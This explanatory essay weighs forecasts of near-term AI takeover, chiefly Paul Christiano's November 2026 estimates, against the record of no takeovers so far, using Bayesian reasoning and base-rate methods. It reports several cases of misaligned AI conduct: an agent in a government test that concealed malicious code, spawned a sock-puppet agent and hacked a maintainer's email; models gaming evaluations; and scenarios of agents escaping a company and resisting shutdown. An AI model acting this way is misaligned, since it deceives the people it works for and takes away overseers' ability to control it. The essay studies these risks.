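# Could AI Take Over Within a Few Years? Weighing the Forecasts Against the Fact That It Has Never Happened

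## What counts as a takeover, and what a probability means for a first-time event

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems pursuing their own goals come to decide what happens in the world, and humans can no longer stop them. For a long time, most people who worried about this thought it was decades away. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of a takeover within three years.

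No AI system has ever taken control of a country, let alone the world. This record is compatible with Christiano's warning, since every kind of event that has happened was once unprecedented, but many people conclude from it that the chance of a takeover must be tiny. How far the record counts against the warning depends on how a takeover is defined and on what a percentage can mean when there are no past cases to count.

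### Takeover, extinction, catastrophe, coup

At the start of his lecture, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) transcribes in part, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after, but he would count a bloodless takeover too, because it would end human self-determination.

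Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover more narrowly in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The AIs must be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend, and no other group of humans may control them. They must also seize effectively all power, rather than acquire it through trades with humans that they largely honour. If AI companies run by AIs bought up the world's economy at fair prices over twenty years, Greenblatt would not call it a takeover, while Christiano's wording seems to count it as one.

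Human extinction is a much narrower event than takeover. Greenblatt counts it as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that on average it would kill about half of the people alive. He attributes about 15 of those 25 percentage points to AIs making the planet uninhabitable by expanding factories and power plants without limit. AIs that actively want people dead and killing during the takeover itself add four or five points each.

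The figure is no higher because, by Greenblatt's estimate, sparing humanity would take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for living humans might be enough. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have some such motive. A reader who commented on the post put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the normal result of a takeover. People can therefore agree on how likely a takeover is and still disagree widely on whether it would kill everyone.

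Surveys of forecasters often cover a third event, a catastrophe measured in deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. A takeover could fall short of that threshold if the AIs had no reason to kill. A war or an engineered epidemic that people started with the help of AI could also pass it without any AI system gaining control.

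People might also use AI to seize power. A head of state or the leadership of an AI company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then no longer need the human cooperation that limits even dictators. Most citizens would be as powerless as after an AI takeover, but humans would still be in charge, and the problem would be whom the AI obeyed. The two cases can overlap. If a ruler believes he commands his AI systems but they are only using him until they no longer need him, his coup is part of an unfinished AI takeover.

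Because of these distinctions, the same percentage can describe very different risks. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Two months later, Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%. If Greenblatt's 25% estimate for extinction given a takeover is right, a 10% chance of takeover brings only a 2.5% chance of extinction by that route, a quarter of Hinton's figure. And if extinction could come only through a takeover, Hinton's 10% would require a 40% chance of takeover. These calculations don't account for any difference in the deadlines.

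The popular shorthand "p(doom)", for the probability of an AI disaster, obscures all of this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use it to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Comparing Elon Musk's 20% with the 10–25% given by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is not very useful unless they meant the same outcome.

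### Credences and how evidence moves them

Hinton told CNN, in remarks quoted by Axios, that anyone who offers such a figure is making a wild guess: "They're just giving you their gut feeling." He has offered 10–20% himself. Such a figure still has a meaning as a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in a takeover thinks it is as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

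A credence can be badly founded or inconsistent with other credences, and inconsistency is easier to catch. It is inconsistent to think that a takeover is less likely within three years than within one, or that extinction by takeover is more likely than takeover. If a credence passes such checks, its quality depends on the reasons behind it.

People usually look to the past for reasons. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a friend opens a restaurant and wants to know whether it will survive its first year. She could look at all new restaurants in the city, previous restaurants at the same address, or restaurants run by first-time owners. Each class gives a different rate, and no formula picks the right one. The problem is worse for AI takeover, because the rate is zero over the roughly seventy years of AI research but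 far above zero over encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, noted that reference classes are on some accounts the best starting point for a forecast, but also that AI beyond the human level is "in a real sense unprecedented".

A starting point of this sort is a prior, a credence before taking some piece of evidence into account. The credence afterwards is the posterior. What connects them is the Bayes factor: how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the chance that something happens set against the chance that it does not:

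posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose someone's credence in a takeover within a few years rises from 0.1% to 10%. Their prior odds are 1 to 999 and their posterior odds are 1 to 9. To justify that change, the evidence must be about 111 times (999 divided by 9) as likely if a takeover is coming as if it is not.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 possible worlds are heading for a takeover, and that the evidence turns up in all 100 of those and in 900 of the others. Anyone who sees it knows they live in one of 1,000 worlds, 100 of which end in a takeover, so the probability of a takeover is 10%.

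A factor of 111 is hard to reach. For instance, we would expect to see very fast AI progress before an early takeover, but also in many worlds where developers keep control. If it appears in every takeover world and in a third of the rest, its Bayes factor is 3, and seeing it raises a credence of 0.1% to 0.3%. Further evidence multiplies the odds again only if it is independent, so ten articles about one test result count as one piece of evidence.

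This doesn't prove that 10% is too high, because forecasters don't have to start at 0.1%. To reach 10% from a prior of 1%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 11. From a prior of 3%, the factor is less than 4, and fast progress alone would come close to that. Much of the disagreement over near-term takeover is about the prior, even where the two sides seem to be arguing about the latest model.

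The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the chance of getting through three years without the event is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that it occurs. But hazards can change. A woman of ninety-five has survived every year of her life, yet her chance of dying in the next one is about one in four, far higher than it was at twenty. The hazard of an AI takeover was presumably nil when computers filled a room and processed payrolls. The years without a takeover are only partial evidence of whether the hazard has risen since, and how steeply, so we also need evidence about AI systems themselves.

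### Forecasts with an "if", and forecasts that do not come true

A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met, while an unconditional forecast has no such condition. Christiano gave both within a minute of each other in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). His unconditional figure was roughly 10% for the coming year, which included the chance that companies or governments slow things down. He said the risk would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead. A headline that leaves out this condition presents a warning about one course of action as a prediction.

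A forecaster can turn conditional forecasts into an unconditional one by averaging them, weighted by the probability of each condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. A catastrophe here means that a tenth of humanity dies within five years. For simplicity, suppose rapid and slow progress are the only two possibilities. A reader who thinks rapid progress has a one-in-four chance then gets 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, and a reader who puts it at three in four gets 8%. Both accept the same expert forecasts, and their estimates differ by a factor of two only because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

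Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. If governments respond to the warnings by forcing a slowdown and no takeover follows, nobody learns whether the estimate for full-speed development was right.

Even a clear forecast is hard to prove wrong with a single event. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover in the coming year a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and an observer trusts them equally. If no takeover happens, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99.9%. The Bayes factor in favour of the second is therefore only 1.11, and the observer's trust in her rises from 50% to about 53%. A takeover would favour the first forecaster by a factor of 100, but that evidence would probably come too late to be useful. Evidence for the second would accumulate over a longer run of years without a takeover.

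Almost any single year's outcome is compatible with a 10% forecast, so a forecaster deserves no credit merely for not being proven wrong. If someone has made many forecasts, we can check whether the events they called 10% likely happened about a tenth of the time. We can't do that for a single first-time event, so we have to rely on the person's record on other questions and the quality of their argument.

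### Where AI stood in December 2026

The hazard may depend on what AI systems can do. The most widely cited measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily work for eight hours, and usually finishes much sooner. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

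METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, the best public models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If that pace lasted, task length would increase tenfold in a year. The models did much worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

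AI was also speeding up the development of AI. This matters because of the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes very rapid because AI systems do the research that improves AI. After examining Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot check much of the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

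Overpowering a government would take far more ability than doing a week of programming. The International AI Safety Report, published in early 2026, judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down. Models have improved a good deal since then, but a forecast of takeover within three years is still mostly about systems that developers have yet to build.

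## Paul Christiano's forecast of November 2026

From 9 to 11 November, Christiano set out his forecast in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto. The three evenings covered alignment, control over AI that improves itself, and governance, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. On 16 November, Patel released an interview in which Christiano put numbers on much of what he had said in the lectures.

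Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He was later technical director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

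Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, finds it odd that a man with these fears would help oversee a leading AI developer. Christiano explained when he joined that he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rises to the occasion. He also wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to do so.

### The figures and their conditions

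Christiano had already published two estimates in September, in a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). With the November figures, that makes seven statements about three events. Some of the statements apply only if developers don't slow down.

| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
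| September statement | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| Podcast | Takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Podcast | Takeover | 1 year | Full speed ahead | Significantly more than 10% |
| Podcast | Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 |
| Lectures | Takeover | 3 years | None | "High" |
| Lectures | Takeover | 3 years | As fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

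The 10% and the coin flip can both hold because the 10% is unconditional, while the coin flip assumes that developers go as fast as they can. A constant 10% a year adds up to 27% over three years, and a coin flip over three years needs about 21% a year. The coin flip should therefore be compared with Christiano's one-year estimate for full-speed development, which he gave only as "significantly more than" 10%. If he meant 20%, the two fit almost exactly. If he meant 15%, the annual risk would have to rise to about 23% in each of the next two years. That is also possible, since he said in the first lecture, as Wells transcribes it, that much of the risk is "further out".

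In November he gave no unconditional probability for three years. He said only that he hoped for better odds than a coin flip because governments might abruptly slow AI development, and that the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. His September figures allow a rough estimate. He gave a 4% chance for the first year and 15% over three years, which leaves about 6% for each of the later years, so he expected the annual risk to rise by about half. If a forecast that starts at 10% rises in the same proportion, it reaches about 35% after three years. That would be consistent with a 50% risk without a slowdown if, for example, he thought a slowdown was as likely as not and would cut the three-year risk to 20%. Much of the difference between 27% and 50% thus depends on what people decide to do, and the rest on how quickly the annual risk rises.

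The one-in-three figure is about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost every task. Such systems could overthrow a government, but they might not. If a takeover within a year is possible only with superintelligence, the full-speed risk for that year can't exceed one in three. A full-speed risk of 20% would then mean that superintelligence leads to a takeover in the same year 60% of the time. This is a bold estimate, because in many of those cases superintelligence would arrive with only a few months of the year left. Christiano may, however, believe that weaker systems could also take over.

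Some press reports have blurred these distinctions. Wilkins opens his article by describing the odds as a coin toss "over the next year or so", although Wells gives the period as three years. Wilkins also quotes Christiano as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that people will be dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage within a year. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 10% Christiano gave Patel, unless the wider range of harms explains the difference. The 20% figure should carry little weight unless the recording confirms it.

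### From automated research to a takeover

Christiano wrote in September that his percentages express subjective beliefs and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. The forecast is still based on an argument with several steps, and the evidence for some of these is much better than for others.

In the passages quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano's main worry for the very short term is that AI systems are doing more and more of the work of developing AI inside the companies that build it. In September, he cited OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, but he called his own forecast extremely uncertain, with a range from several months to several years.

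His most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In the second lecture, he argued that AI had produced a bigger surge of mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had seen, according to Josh Scott's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He then asked what would happen if machine learning saw a similar surge. He conceded that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. A computer can check a finished proof with little computing power, while a new training method may need a long and expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works. But AI companies are investing far more money and attention in automating their own research than they ever put into mathematics.

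He also pointed to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. This is more direct evidence, because it concerns AI research itself. But twice the earlier pace is far from research without humans, and METR had found the models poor at work that calls for judgment. The evidence supports the claim that automation is well under way, but the date of its completion is a matter of judgment, and people who share Christiano's fears disagree with him about it. Greenblatt told Patel in August that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031 (interview summarized in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026). He said this before the October results, but a takeover in 2027 by Christiano's route would require full automation about three years earlier than Greenblatt expected.

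The next step is the intelligence explosion. Once AI systems do all the research, any improvement in their methods also improves the researchers, or allows the same chips to run more of them. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose doubling the efficiency of the methods takes a year and lets twice as many automated researchers work on the next doubling. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Progress keeps accelerating until something else runs short, such as chips for experiments. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and progress slows.

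Christiano thinks the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both the growing difficulty and the shortage of chips, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. Six months of fully automated research could then bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models use. He believes this would produce superintelligence. Greenblatt expects a milder acceleration, with four or five years of AI progress in one year. Christiano counts only progress in algorithms, so the two forecasts aren't exactly comparable, but he clearly expects the faster jump.

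Other researchers' estimates for this step differ by a factor of two or three. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, put it at more than 50%. They meant one that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Spread evenly over two years, their figures come to about 11% and at least 29% a year. Christiano's one in three is close to Kokotajlo's figure, but it assumes that nobody slows down.

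Fast progress would lead to a takeover only if the systems had goals that conflicted with human control. Christiano traces such goals to the way developers train AI agents. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the grader can't tell good work from work that merely looks good, the training strengthens deception along with competence. A system that has learned to pursue high scores has a reason to hide its mistakes, and a capable enough system has a reason to seek control over the people and machines that score it.

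In the lectures he supported this with a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software platform GitHub to complete a challenge. When the human maintainers obstructed it, the agent concealed what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for the request. It also hacked the email account of the person who maintained the code.

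This is good evidence that an AI agent will deceive people who obstruct its task. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the agent was still working on a challenge that humans had set. To conclude that a system will want lasting power over humans, one has to assume that the habit generalizes as systems become more capable and the stakes rise. Christiano thinks the risk is real and that the problem gets harder during an intelligence explosion. According to Patel, he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves during the explosion.

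Testing is less reassuring than one might expect. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. If a misaligned model would behave as well in a test as an aligned one, good behaviour has a Bayes factor close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's credence. But the fact that a model could be hiding misalignment does not show that it is misaligned, so the positive case for misalignment still has to come from incidents like the one on GitHub.

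Christiano expects control to fail first inside an AI company. In October he predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be extremely hard for people to follow, and that people would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes the scenario from the podcast. A swarm of agents gains effective control of the company that built it, in something like a much larger version of the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents copy themselves to computers outside the company until billions of copies control the internet's infrastructure, and then they overthrow the US government.

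For this part, Christiano has some evidence about the companies' defences. He told Patel, according to Constantin, that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If amateurs can get in from outside, a highly capable system already working inside should be able to gain such access more easily. The break-ins aren't evidence about what goals such a system would have.

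The forecast that AI would seize power outside the company rests almost entirely on judgment. In the lectures Christiano described an AI system that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals off against each other. If the government tried to shut it down, the system could spread confusion, and ordinary citizens might be unable to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, a government abusing AI or the technology companies. All of this is conceivable, and people have used each of these methods against one another. But nobody has seen an AI system try them on a national scale, and the systems that might succeed do not exist yet.

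Christiano thinks people might be unable to stop when things start to go wrong. Thieves could steal the models or the methods, and if a company then paused for safety, a rival country would race ahead. He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States recognizes the danger only after an adversary has the crucial technology. He also fears that AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which leaves little time to develop ways to stop it.

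He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now and fix their security first, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He acknowledged that few people share this view. Much of the risk he sees comes from an inability to slow down, and developers could fix some of that before anyone solves alignment.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the argument is old. Mowshowitz remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. In February 2023 Christiano gave a talk on the subject, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), which he introduced to fellow researchers as "a little bit on the crazier end". By September 2026 he was writing that recent progress in capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment had persuaded him that loss of control was a meaningful risk in the very near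 term.

Two months later, Christiano sounded more alarmed. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that he told the Toronto audience the previous three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect shortly before something really bad. When Patel asked what had changed his view, Christiano cited METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

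If Christiano's credence in a takeover within a year really went from 4% to 10%, his odds went from 1:24 to 1:9. To justify that change, the new evidence would have to be about 2.7 times as likely if a takeover is coming within a year as if one isn't. That is a fairly modest requirement, which would be met if such rapid progress were nearly certain before an early takeover and had a chance of a little over a third otherwise. But the mathematical results and METR's finding are partly signs of the same thing, so he can't treat them as fully independent evidence.

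He may also have changed his mind less than it seems from these numbers. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is a loose phrase. The halfway point between 1% and 10% is about 3% when measured by ratios, so his September estimate of 4% would already have been nearer to 10%. The lectures and the podcast clearly show that he had become more worried, but not by how much.

### What other insiders expect

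Others in the industry also see a serious risk. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, but judged the risk from the models of the time to be low.

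Hubinger's 10% is for extinction, a narrower event than the takeover Christiano forecast, and it covers ten years instead of one. If extinction can come only through a takeover, dividing Hubinger's 10% by Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover leads to extinction gives a 40% chance of takeover over the decade. That is about 5% a year, half of Christiano's figure for the coming year. Since Hubinger regarded existing models as low-risk, he presumably puts less than 5% on the first year and more on the later ones.

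Hinton's 10% was also for extinction, and he gave no deadline. When he introduced Christiano in Toronto, he did not estimate the chance of takeover, but he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

Amodei's 10–25% covers more than AI systems acting on their own. In a 2023 interview on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, he gave it as the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, including through misuse by people and conflict between states. He set no time limit. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that the risks could be "very small" with the right choices, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). This statement is also conditional, and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, disputes it. He thinks very small risks would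 take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

Greenblatt's estimate is the best comparison with Christiano's because it is about takeover. In August he gave roughly 35–40% for some form of AI takeover by 2040. Most of that risk must lie in the 2030s, because he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his median date for AI that beats all humans on the job was around 2033. His figure for the next twelve months would presumably be below the 3.5% or so a year that an even spread would give, and much lower than Christiano's.

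So the insiders support Christiano's claim that the risk is serious, but give much less support to his dates. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses would be, because they read the same papers, react to the same incidents and have often worked together. Many of them also chose this career because they already thought the danger was large. Panels that include people from outside the field tend to give lower estimates of the risk.

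### Objections to the mechanism

Some critics accept that AI is improving quickly but deny that this leads to a takeover in the way Christiano describes. The critic Steckler objects that military power is hard to seize. Going from control of the internet to control of an army is indeed a large step. Soldiers physically guard weapons, and many military systems have no connection to public networks. An army also needs fuel, spare parts and people who obey, and an AI system would not gain troops by controlling every server in the country.

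However, Christiano's scenario does not require the AI to defeat an army in battle, which human coup plotters seldom do either. Plotters try to convince enough officers that the outcome is already settled, or to keep them confused until it is. An AI system with human allies and control over communications could attempt the same. It might also wait, because armed forces are likely to hand more of their work to AI over time. The objection therefore weakens the one-year estimate most. It has less force over three years, and how much less depends on how fast armies automate.

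The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence. He sees intelligence as a set of limited skills for solving particular problems, not a general power that a machine could have in unlimited quantity. A system that proves theorems brilliantly may be no good at commanding troops or manipulating politicians. It would also have to learn about the world through slow experiments, as people do, because nobody can work out by thought alone how a particular minister will react to a threat.

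Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, answered this type of objection in his 2023 essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that the case for an intelligence explosion needs intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that other concepts do. Strength is also a fuzzy concept, since a weightlifter and a rower are strong in different ways, yet both are stronger than a toddler at almost anything. The "bitter lesson" is AI researchers' experience that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems designed for one skill.

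The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The same general models improved at mathematics, programming and computer security together, which counts against the view that these are separate skills. But their judgment has lagged well behind, so progress has been uneven. Pinker's view would also not by itself rule out a takeover, because an AI system with only a few superhuman skills could still be dangerous if those skills were hacking, persuasion and AI research. On learning from the world, Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely in a data centre could end up with abilities that left humans little chance against it, though no one has yet built a system that would test this.

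Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept more of Christiano's view. They consider AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep growing fast and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they don't assume that this automation will lead to superintelligence, and they think how fast people and organizations change will matter more than how fast the technology does. A hospital or a ministry that gets a better model still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is consistent with METR's results.

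This account is persuasive about AI's effects on the economy, but less so about the early part of Christiano's scenario, which takes place inside a few companies that adopt new AI faster than anyone else and can automate their own research without permission from outside institutions such as hospitals. The chasm is a greater obstacle to his scenario. If good AI research depends on choosing the right questions, automation could stall where answers are no longer easy to check, and the explosion would not start.

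Kapoor and his co-authors call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to reform institutions. Christiano also wants stronger institutions, above all ones that can slow AI development when it becomes dangerous. They disagree about how much time there is. If organizations set the pace of change, they will have years to notice problems and adapt. If superintelligence can follow within six months of full automation, slow institutions would delay the response to a takeover more than they would delay the takeover itself.

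## What a record of zero takeovers shows

Some people distrust Christiano's forecast without disputing its steps. They point out that people have often predicted disaster from new technology, that most of those disasters never happened, and that AI has not yet taken over anything. Geer (2015) described the same reaction in computer security, where experts kept warning of a "Digital Pearl Harbor", a crippling surprise attack on computer networks. He wrote that a member of the public would probably reply that "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now", and that each day without such an attack makes it more likely that there will never be one.

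### The base-rate objection

A careful sceptic accepts that unprecedented things happen, but argues that most alarming novelties come to nothing, so a new alarm should start with a low credence that only strong evidence should raise. A persuasive story is not strong evidence. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) observed that it is much easier to describe how the world might be destroyed than how everything might hold together, so "the longer you talk about it, the more pessimistic you will become". If clever people can construct a convincing route to catastrophe whether or not one is coming, then such a route has a Bayes factor close to 1, meaning it should barely change how likely we think catastrophe is.

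In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks people who call a forecast too wild to believe usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, someone can find no flaw in a founder's plan to build the next Google and still doubt she will succeed, because there may be millions of start-ups and hardly any of them become Google. Karnofsky first reacted to forecasts about AI in the same way, and he still considers that reaction a reasonable starting point.

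A rule can be right almost every time and still fail at its purpose. *Rock is Strong* retells Scott Alexander's example of a security guard at a pillow shop, who checks every noise and always finds it was the wind. If he stopped checking and assumed every noise was the wind, he would be right nearly every night for years but miss the one robbery he was there to stop.

There have also been fewer false alarms than people tend to assume. *On AI Doom* (2026) looked for earlier cases in which experts seriously feared for human survival over a long period, and found only nuclear weapons. The worry about genetic engineering in the 1970s was not about extinction, and scientists lifted their moratorium within about a year. The millennium bug did frighten people, but companies and governments spent an estimated $300–600 billion on repairs beforehand, and many systems would otherwise have failed. A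 base rate from cases like this one reflects what happened when people took precautions, so it can't show that ignoring the next alarm would be safe.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Engineers and doctors often need to estimate the frequency of an accident that has not happened yet, but they have no single accepted method. Raymond Freeman found 13 ways to do it, according to Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*.

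One of the oldest methods is Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to takeover, it treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing the event. Before seeing any trials, it considers every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n years without the event, the high values have become implausible, and the average of what remains is:

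chance of the event next year = 1 / (n + 2)

One would get the same answer by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without it. To find the risk over three years, we multiply the chances of getting through each of them:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × (n + 3)/(n + 4) = (n + 1)/(n + 4)

The three-year risk is therefore 3/(n + 4). People usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If we count the 70 years since then, n is 70 and the risk is 3/74, or about 4%.

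The Jeffreys prior, named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight than Laplace's rule to chances near 0 and near 1, since many things almost never happen or almost always do. It is equivalent to adding half an imaginary event and half an imaginary non-event to the record, so after n years without a takeover, the chance of one in the next year is 0.5/(n + 1). After 70 such years, the three-year risk is about 2%, half of what Laplace's rule gives.

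The rule of three estimates a ceiling on a risk without using a prior. If an event has a chance p of happening in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians treat as the ceiling. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication. For seventy years without a takeover, the ceiling is 3/70, or 4.3% a year, which is about 12% over three years. A higher risk would fit the record badly, but the actual risk could be a thousandth of the ceiling.

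Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) showed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* how much these answers depend on prior beliefs. Their example was a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the ceiling on the reaction rate at 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If we assume beforehand that the new agent is probably about as dangerous, the same 167 patients give a best estimate of 0.02% and a ceiling of 0.11%. Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior ignore this kind of knowledge, and a record with no events does little to make up for it.

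### Which years count

All these methods need a number of trials, which the record doesn't determine. We could start counting in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, on the grounds that earlier AI systems were too limited to matter. That leaves four years. Laplace's rule then gives a three-year risk of 37.5%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 23%. The ceiling rises to 89%. We used an exact calculation for the ceiling, since the rule of three is unreliable for so few trials. These figures are higher than the earlier 4% and 2% only because we left out the previous 66 years, which covered systems such as payroll programs, chess computers and spam filters.

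A stricter count includes only systems that would have been able to take over, and as far as anyone knows, there have been none. With n at zero, Laplace's rule gives 75% and the Jeffreys prior 69%. Both figures follow from the assumption that the event has a 50% chance of happening in the first year, not from any information about AI. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Tom Davidson notes that on this assumption the Gherkin, an office tower in London, had a 50% chance of collapsing in the year after it opened.

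*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* traces the problem to the assumption that all probabilities are equally likely at the start, which makes a probability between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many things happen only in rare circumstances, so their probabilities belong in the lower range, while it is hard to think of a reason why a probability should fall in the upper one.

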